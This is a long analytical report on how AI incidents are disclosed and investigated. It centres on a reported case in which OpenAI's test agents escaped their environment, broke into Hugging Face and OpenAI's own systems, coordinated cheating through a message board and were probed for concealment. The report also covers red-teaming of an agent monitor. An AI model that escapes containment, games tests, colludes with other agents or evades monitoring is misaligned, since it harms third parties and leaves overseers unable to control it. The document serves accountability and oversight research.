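OpenAI's report quotes Modal's denial of a wider compromise but includes no equivalent statement from Organization 1, and outsiders cannot question Organization 1 themselves. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word that the harm there did not go beyond one user's account.

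Organization 1 may have asked to stay anonymous. Withholding its name also helps protect the account's owner, though on a large platform the name alone would not identify one user. The stronger reason in July was that the agents had stored files publicly, and the name could have led people to search for them. OpenAI began a process to preserve and remove those files on 19 or 20 July, so this risk was probably much smaller by the time the report came out.

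### Agreements to share information

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats and preparing for incidents.

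This agreement does not clearly cover a case in which a developer's own agent attacks another company. Such an attack might count as evidence of a dangerous capability, since the Forum's examples include autonomy and offensive hacking. The open connection in Irregular's tests is a weaker fit because it was a fault in a contractor's setup, but it affected four of the six members.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information and that this had supported their safety work. It described the kinds of material they shared, such as collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but gave no example that an outsider could check. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, but OpenAI reported learning about its own case from Irregular on 29 July. Outsiders cannot tell whether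 the Forum passed on a warning between those dates, because it publishes no cases or counts.

In May, the Forum argued in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels are generally better than mandatory reports for near misses and early warnings, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, but OpenAI's staff saw early warnings in May and June, and the company has not said that it shared them with other developers at the time.

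On 9 November, governments and companies made a broader promise in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Its wording on incidents is much weaker, as signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

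The Paris text covers "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include warnings like those at OpenAI in June. But it sets no deadline, lists no facts that an alert must contain and creates no body to receive alerts. The alerts would pass between companies and governments, with no promise to inform the public. The signatories agreed to publish only the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, in a standard format and a shared repository.

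The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the signing. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and neither includes the US, China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta have confirmed break-ins by their models during Irregular's tests, so two companies with relevant incidents to share have not signed. Stanciuc also reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

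### Public lists of incidents

Public databases make incidents easier to find, but most depend on somebody having published an account. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database by entering the report's web address, title, author, date and text. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident and review unclear cases. They do not have the companies' logs, so they can check that a source supports an entry but can seldom check whether the source is right.

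Editors at the AI Incident Database dated the Hugging Face intrusion to 11 July and noted that they had inferred the date from the company's reference to a weekend. They also added outside researchers' findings from September to the entry.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label and summarise news stories, and warns that the results do not represent its official views. The monitor has at least three entries for the Hugging Face intrusion. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, correctly names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated a week later, calls the system ChatGPT.

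OpenAI's full report, published on 26 August, attributes the Hugging Face attack to models being tested on ExploitGym and says that OpenAI stopped its own test runs. The next day, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) blamed a new feature of OpenAI's coding tool and said that Hugging Face had to halt experiments. Counting these entries as separate incidents would give three instead of one, with a different cause for the last.

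MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, has run an AI incident-sharing scheme since 2024. Organisations submit incidents, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing them with participants. The scheme could collect cases that companies would never publish, but people outside it cannot check them.

METR's catalogue has 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. From more than 100 test solutions it judged to be cheating, METR chose the 18 that looked most interesting in a quick review. The catalogue therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

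METR assigned each incident to a broad level of severity, and Claude Opus 4.7 then gave it a more precise score within that level. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7. There is no evidence that the model favoured itself, but having another developer's model score the incidents too would be a simple check.

No agent in the 44 catalogued incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That is true of these incidents, but one in which an agent successfully destroyed the evidence would be less likely to be catalogued, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

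| Arrangement | Who submits | What somebody checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No published verification process | Public cases and counts |
| Paris Call | Signatories, if they set up a system | Nothing so far | Deadlines, required facts and a recipient |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a published report | Editors compare the entry with its sources | Unpublished incidents and private logs |
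| OECD monitor | Nobody; it draws on news stories | Software classifies the stories | Reliable merging of duplicates and correction of errors |
| MITRE's scheme | Participating organisations | Outsiders cannot see the checks | Public access and identifying details |
| METR's catalogue | METR, from tests, public documents and companies | METR grades severity, with help from a model | A representative sample and, in many cases, full transcripts |

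According to The Decoder, METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would run or at least review these investigations. That would help with the main weakness of the public lists, that they cannot include incidents a company has not recorded or disclosed.

### Reasons for withholding details

Early on, companies most often disclose little because the investigation is unfinished. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce "premature and unreliable reports" if authorities expect a full analysis. This is a good reason to delay conclusions about causes, but a company can still publish the facts it has and list the open questions. Hugging Face did so three days after the intrusion ended. The gradual changes in OpenAI's account also show that a company can correct early errors,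 as long as it dates its corrections.

Legal privilege is less visible to the public. In the US, it generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. A company has a better chance of keeping a forensic report out of court if its lawyers hire the investigators.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the effects of legal privilege in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, limited who could see their findings, and sometimes stopped them from writing a final report. The company's own security staff could then miss lessons from the attack. Without a final report, the company may also have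 no complete account to release to outsiders later.

In July, OpenAI said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to validate OpenAI's understanding of the incident. In August, it wrote that it had used outside lawyers and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including CrowdStrike. Companies commonly use this arrangement to support a claim of legal privilege, though the wording does not prove that OpenAI claims privilege over CrowdStrike's work. OpenAI's report presents the company's own conclusions, so readers cannot see exactly what CrowdStrike examined or whether it disagreed with anything.

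Legal privilege does not justify hiding the underlying facts, because a log entry does not become privileged when a lawyer reads it. The protection for forensic reports is also limited. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on its data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

Companies reasonably worry that if they publish part of a privileged report, a court could order them to release more of it. They can reduce this risk by commissioning a separate factual report for the public. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood shows that outside experts can publish findings while a company's lawyers run their own inquiry.

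Trade secrets justify withholding details of how a company trains its models or arranges its internal network, but rarely the date of an incident or the kind of harm. OpenAI disclosed that its research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that it had trained the model for persistence and teamwork, without publishing the training methods. If information is more sensitive, a company can state what kind it has removed. Redwood Research and METR also stated whether they thought anything important was missing that they could not describe.

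The strongest reason for temporary secrecy is that some details would help attackers. JFrog's customers needed time to update before anyone published a working method. After that, the case for disclosure grows stronger, because defenders need enough detail to recognise the same attack. Elastic could match its detection rules to the intrusion only because Hugging Face had described its stages.

A victim may also want privacy, especially if it has weak security or if naming it would put its customers at risk. The developer can let the victim decide whether to be named and, if it declines, describe it in general terms, such as "a small software company" or "a public database". The developer should also say whether the victim has confirmed the account. Anonymity is harder to justify when only the developer benefits from it.

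Reputation probably influences many companies' decisions about what to publish, though they seldom cite it. OpenAI titled its first post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title does not mention that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Candour can attract scrutiny, but a common minimum for disclosure would reduce this disadvantage, because no company would stand out merely for publishing the basic facts.

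### A minimum notice

Several proposals describe what an AI incident report should contain. Dixon and Frase's *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), a follow-up to their work on hybrid reporting, recommended recording the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people or organisations affected and the circumstances. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focused on the information needed to explain an agent's behaviour, including activity logs, system documentation and details of its tools. It also distinguished what belongs in a report from what companies should keep for investigators.

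The nine facts below adapt these proposals to a short public notice. None requires a company to publish a transcript, a password or a working attack. A "yes" scores one point and a "partly" scores half a point. A company also gets half a point for stating that it does not know something.

| Fact | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| When the activity began and ended | Partly: mentions a weekend | No |
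| When and how somebody noticed it | Yes: earlier that week, through AI-assisted detection | Partly: found by its security team, with no date |
| How the agent got in, in general terms | Yes | Yes |
| What harm followed | Partly: internal datasets and credentials, with no numbers | Partly: test solutions, with no wider scope |
| Which model, with which safeguards | Partly: openly unknown | Partly: one of two models named; safeguards reduced |
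| What the agent's instructions and permitted access were | No | Partly: the type of test and its network limits |
| Which records the company examined | Yes: more than 17,000 logged events | No |
| Whom the company had told | Yes: law enforcement, with a promise to contact affected parties | Partly: Hugging Face and the software's maker |
| What was still unresolved | Yes: the model and the effect on customers | Partly: "preliminary findings", with no list of open questions |
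| Total | 6.5 out of 9 | 4 out of 9 |

Some of these scores are debatable, and the two companies had different information. Hugging Face could not have known the agents' instructions, while OpenAI had been investigating its link to the intrusion for only a day. But OpenAI knew by then that its alert had come on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and publishing that date would not have helped attackers.

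A notice can score high and still be inaccurate. OpenAI got a full point for explaining how its agents reached the internet, and it later changed that explanation.

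## Outside investigators working inside a lab

Three outside researchers started work at OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July 2026, eight days after the company announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, on a contract with METR. They initially had two days to study an attack by hundreds of agents. OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August. Their findings came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

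OpenAI's first explanation of how its agents reached the internet was wrong, so it matters that outside investigators have read the records. How far readers can rely on the investigators' interpretation depends on the terms OpenAI set.

### The terms at OpenAI

The two sides agreed that Wijk and colleagues would investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to their behaviour.

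OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. The question was worth asking because the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It was also the question most likely to produce an answer favorable to OpenAI, because it shifts some of the blame from the model to the test.

METR took no fee, as is its policy. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days, because three people could not have read that many transcripts unaided. This probably had little influence on METR, which had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August. The investigators did most of their reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, which is a bigger weakness. They also needed OpenAI to switch off the model's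 cybersecurity filters, which interfered with the work at first, and to raise their usage limit tenfold.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested data and OpenAI's staff compiled it. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had shut the model down four days before the agreement. Withdrawing a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but OpenAI encrypted the model, which suggests that it kept a copy. A supervised test could have shown how readily the model would attack again.

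OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published findings, and nearly everything the investigators saw was non-public. OpenAI removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred. The investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

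In return, they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They also state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, so a reader who trusts the three of them knows roughly where the gaps are.

### What the exclusions leave open

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement also limited the investigation to seven specific questions.

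The most important omission is how the behaviour arose in training. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether shutting down the research model removed the problem or only one example of it. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why so many of them accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, but following it up was out of scope. Two other questions were also out of scope: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

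The end date excluded the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. In some ways this attack is the more worrying episode, because the agents were gaining power inside the company that was supposed to control them. The public has only OpenAI's account of what those agents did and why.

Wijk and colleagues also say they did not examine the safeguards or how well OpenAI investigated and responded. Staff let the run continue after an alert on 27 June. That decision fell within the dates OpenAI chose, but its subject put it outside the investigators' scope, so their silence about it does not imply approval. They thought it likely that OpenAI's usual cybersecurity filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

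The investigators also did not check OpenAI's technical report or see it before publication. The two documents appeared on the same day, so a reader could easily take one as an endorsement of the other. OpenAI drew on the inquiry when it wrote its report, so a finding that appears in both does not always have two independent sources.

### The critics and METR's answer

Many online critics welcomed the inquiry and praised the researchers, but thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive. They objected to the size of the team, the single week of activity and the list of permitted questions. They also pointed out that without the main model, nobody could run experiments on what had caused its behaviour. Some suspected that OpenAI was mostly protecting research secrets.

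The harshest critics denied that the inquiry was independent. They argued that a company that can edit the findings and decide whether the investigators come back gets credit for outside scrutiny without accepting much of it. One suggestion was to copy the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes in the US, and legally require companies to cooperate after sufficiently serious incidents.

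METR's best answer is that OpenAI widened the access twice, in response to gaps the investigators had pointed out. The extra visits changed the findings. An agent named "PHASEONE" had handed out hundreds of assignments and organised much of the cheating, but until the third visit the investigators thought the name, which kept turning up in the messages, referred to a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, they might well have missed one of the central agents.

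This is good evidence against a cover-up, because a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to invite the investigators back and give them more data. It answers the complaint about scope less well, because the new data still covered the same questions and dates.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their claims and conclusions.

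The admission largely confirms what the critics feared, even if OpenAI threatened nobody. Investigators who need to be invited to the next inquiry have a reason to be gentle in this one, and better contract terms can reduce that pressure but not remove it. The pressure probably affected the tone more than the facts, but readers cannot tell which passages it changed.

### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal covers both the character of the misbehaviour and its causes in training. The inquiry at OpenAI provided much more information about the misbehaviour's character than about its causes.

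| METR's proposal | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Identify the models, the conditions and the active safeguards | Mostly; the effectiveness of the safeguards was out of scope |
| Follow how the agents' reasoning changed | Yes |
| Look for deception and for collusion between agents | Yes |
| Test whether the agents would have gone further | No |
| Trace the behaviour to particular training runs | No |
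| Judge whether the planned fixes address the causes | No |
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| See complete transcripts or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected and supplied |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | No |
| Retrain without parts of the data, for the deepest inquiries | No |
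| Take weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had accepted in the proposal that a narrower initial inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard, the work at OpenAI was a good first stage, and it took less than a month from start to publication. But OpenAI had no obligation to allow a second stage.

Outside investigators have since done some of the missing work separately. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking a single safeguard, OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and had found several new weaknesses. By comparison, the investigation of the whole intrusion took six days. The METR and Redwood employees tested the monitoring OpenAI had by then, so their findings provide little evidence of how the company handled its alerts in June and July.

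### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, that it had signed an agreement for an outside inquiry into its incidents. METR's involvement had already been useful, since preparing material for METR had turned up the fourth incident. The prospect of outside review can make a company search its records more carefully, even before the reviewer has found anything.

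METR's list of updates had no report on the Claude incidents as of 23 November. This is only weak evidence that METR had not published one, because the list also omits the Hugging Face inquiry.

METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic since September, both about a general risk report from August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but did not. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

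For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and kept the right to redact any of it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So a broad right to redact doesn't have to prevent public disagreement, at least when the company uses it with restraint. But a review of a risk report is an easier test than an inquiry into a break-in, where the findings could end up in a lawsuit.

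### Assessors who stay

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a lab for weeks or months with some of the access that employees have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), however, cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

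The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But limiting each assessor to one lab would make it harder to notice problems that several labs share, such as the open connection in Irregular's tests.

Anthropic published its terms for outside investigators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in its offices, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as colleagues. METR can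 publish its assessments of both incidents and general risks. Anthropic can demand redactions only in categories it has defined in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Some evaluators get less favorable terms. Anthropic acknowledges that it approves reports by new evaluators before publication, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) explains. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which knows from experience what a victim would want to find out.

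OpenAI's equivalent, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, followed on 16 November and covers four organisations:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward.) It also plans another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it explains that they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
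- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

Investigators with METR's access to saved versions of the model and to transcripts from training could have answered several of the questions that were out of scope in August. But none of the four assignments was to investigate a particular incident.

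| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's assessors, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | None stated, though the right to redact was very broad | None; Anthropic approves reports by new evaluators | None announced; assessors publish their own findings |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
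| Comment on redactions | In wording agreed with OpenAI, plus a general statement | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Delay | None stated | None reported | OpenAI can request time before publication |
| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 in free model use | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | METR's standard policy is to take no fee |

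Delaying publication can be legitimate. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is how security researchers already treat software flaws. Delay makes less sense for a finding about a past decision, because there is nothing to fix before publication.

OpenAI's rule about conversations with staff could matter more after an incident. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told an assessor that a manager had dismissed an alert, and nobody had written this down. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and say that it limited its conclusions, but the public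 would not learn what the engineer had said.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, and also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to the lab it assesses has a potential conflict of interest.

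Payment is a problem for the whole field. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. But in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that there is no settled system for funding such work, and that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. METR can live on donations, but if outside assessment becomes a large commercial business, most assessors probably won't be able to, and the labs will be their obvious customers.

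Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The daily access is similar, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate what they may look at, because their authority comes from the law. METR has more freedom to publish its findings than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential.

### A public board and the Microsoft case

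The closest precedent in cybersecurity is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and private experts that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. Its best-known inquiry was into a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State Department. A victim was the first to notice the intrusion, as at Hugging Face.

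In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation saying that the hackers had probably got the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate and that it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft did not correct the public version until 12 March 2024, when the board was finishing its work and had repeatedly asked about a correction.

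Without the board, people might still believe the crash dump theory. Customers who relied on it would have wrongly thought Microsoft knew how the key had leaked and had fixed the flaw. The board also concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The agreement between METR and OpenAI ruled out this kind of judgement.

The board managed this without the power to demand documents or testimony. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, as OpenAI did with METR, but Microsoft did not choose the questions. Official standing can partly substitute for subpoena power. Refusing to help a government panel would have been risky for a company that sells so much software to the government.

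The board's weakness was that it depended on the government of the day, which could stop its work even though Microsoft could not. Under the presidential order that created it, the board was supposed to start with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that had reached several federal agencies, but it reviewed a different problem first and never published a review of that campaign. In January 2025, after a change of administration, the Department of Homeland Security ended the board's work by dismissing all of its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

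The NTSB is much sturdier because Congress created it as an independent agency. It can issue subpoenas and inspect wreckage and records. Manufacturers and airlines send technical experts to help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis and decides on the probable cause. It cannot issue fines, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

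### Invitation or legal power

The main argument for inviting investigators is that companies show them material they would fight to withhold from government officials. In the case of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks. California's subpoena, according to the state's complaint, produced mostly public material and redacted messages.

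The state also alleges that OpenAI told it of more than 80 losses of control. METR and Redwood could not have published such a figure, whatever their access, because the scope of their investigation excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The state may have learned more about the company than they did, though it learned less about the agents.

This suggests that inviting investigators in works reasonably well for questions about how a model behaved, which the company also wants answered and needs help with, but badly for questions about what staff knew, who decided to continue and whether the published account is complete. A company has good reasons to leave those questions out of the agreement, and an investigator who insists on them may not be let in. Answering them requires an investigator with the legal power to demand records and question people, and the independence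 to choose what to investigate.

Giving investigators legal power could make companies less candid, as companies often argue. A criminal or consumer-protection inquiry very likely does, since its purpose is to find somebody liable. The NTSB's record is the best reason to think that investigators can have legal power and still get candid answers, provided that they cannot punish anyone and their conclusions stay out of court. An AI board would also need strict rules for protecting secrets, because the training records that would explain an agent's behaviour often contain the developer's most valuable ones, whereas the evidence in a plane crash rarely contains the manufacturer's.

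A public board would also need qualified investigators and a large budget. Few people outside the labs can make sense of transcripts like these, and many of them work for groups such as METR, Redwood and Apollo, so the board would probably have to borrow them, as the NTSB borrows engineers. The board also could not count on free use of the developer's model, and at the rate METR and Redwood were using it, a three-month inquiry would cost about $6 million in model use alone.

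## Testing whether a reconstruction is complete and accurate

Even an investigator with excellent access must check whether the records are accurate and cover everything important. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two records of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had supplied: a copy of the agents' message board and a set of transcripts. Each message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that posted it, so the investigators could check one record against the other.

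### Tracing messages to their authors

The copied board had about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million began with a prefix the agents had adopted to mark their messages, and most of those were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. Removing the fragments left about 63,000 ordinary messages.

Completeness is the share of the relevant activity that the transcripts contain. To measure it, the investigators drew 100 of these messages at random, and an AI agent searched the transcripts for each message's author. If such a search finds 80 of the 100 authors, the transcripts probably cover about 80% of what agents posted. Investigators can make this estimate without knowing how many agents took part.

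The investigators first ran this test in early August on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known steps of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI later searched in more detail and traced six of the 15. It also drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

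A search for known steps mostly finds agents that did what the investigators already know about. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location and prefix. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages, this time on any topic.

The AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of the messages. For six more, it identified an agent but not the action. In five of those six, the transcript had ended too early or had lost some activity when the agent's container (its isolated working environment) reset. One message remained unexplained. The report's breakdown adds up to 101 rather than 100, apparently because one message, posted by a program that an agent had left running, appears in two categories.

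### How much a sample of 100 can prove

If the transcripts cover a share p of all messages and the investigators draw n messages independently, the number they can trace follows a binomial distribution. The chance of tracing exactly k of them is C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from n.

The lower end of a 95% interval is the true share, p, at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 99 of 100 messages traced, solving 100p^99(1 − p) + p^100 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.946. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

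| Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 transcripts, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | 25% of about 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| 1,300 transcripts, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| 1,300 transcripts, agent identified | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to nearly 100% |

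Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their larger set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant message board activity. This is a reasonable best estimate, but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. They also describe four of the 99 identifications as only likely, and counting just the 95 clear ones gives an interval of about 89% to 98%.

They estimated that the transcripts preserved a bit over 90% of the activity. The sample would also be consistent with 86%, but a separate calculation supports their figure. Using the timing of container resets, they estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board. Transcripts that end early would account for some more of the missing activity.

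Coverage of the Hugging Face attack is less certain than coverage of the whole board. If about 15 of the new messages concerned the attack, as in the earlier sample, even tracing all 15 would put the lower bound at only 78%. There is no obvious reason the attackers' transcripts would be harder to find, since the new selection rule did not depend on what an agent was working on. A larger sample would still have been useful, because tracing 990 of 1,000 messages would raise the lower bound to about 98.2%.

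These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the search works, but OpenAI's recheck of the 15 messages showed that the investigators' first search had missed half of the authors it could have found. Such misses make the transcripts look less complete than they are.

An AI agent can also make the opposite mistake and match a message to the wrong author. The investigators told their agent to try again with creative methods whenever it failed, which may encourage weak matches. Investigators could check for this by mixing in messages whose authors are known to be missing from the transcripts and counting how many the agent matches anyway.

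### What tracing cannot find

A message sample can reveal a missing author only if that author posted to the sampled board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be absent from the sample, and OpenAI's selection rule would probably have excluded its transcript too. The test could therefore give a result of 100% even if a whole group of agents was missing.

The agents also communicated through other parts of the package store, including an earlier message board that was active about five hours before the main one. They exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the copied board contains at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication within the store. Wijk and colleagues thought this was consistent with what they saw, but didn't check it carefully.

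If the board holds 95% of the store's communication and the transcripts contain the exact action behind 93% of the board's messages, the investigators could trace at least 88% (0.95 × 0.93) of the store's communication to an action. The real share is probably higher because the transcripts also include some messages that agents sent elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable estimate for communication outside the store.

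The sample also excluded files, although agents used them to share tools and findings. The investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them (77%), but they ran or inspected far fewer. The reconstruction may therefore cover the discussion of a file well without showing what the file contained.

Investigators could use Hugging Face's own log of about 17,600 actions to find agents that never used the board, because the log does not depend on OpenAI's records. Hugging Face grouped the actions into roughly 6,280 clusters, according to the extract Schneier reproduces.

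An investigator could draw 100 of these actions and look for them in OpenAI's transcripts. Any action without a matching transcript might have come from an agent that the message sample could never have revealed. Hugging Face's log also has gaps, but they are unlikely to match those in OpenAI's records exactly. Wijk and colleagues instead relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

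### Rebuilding the times of events

The order of events shows who discovered something and who copied it, but the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it could not recover them all with the time and computing power available.

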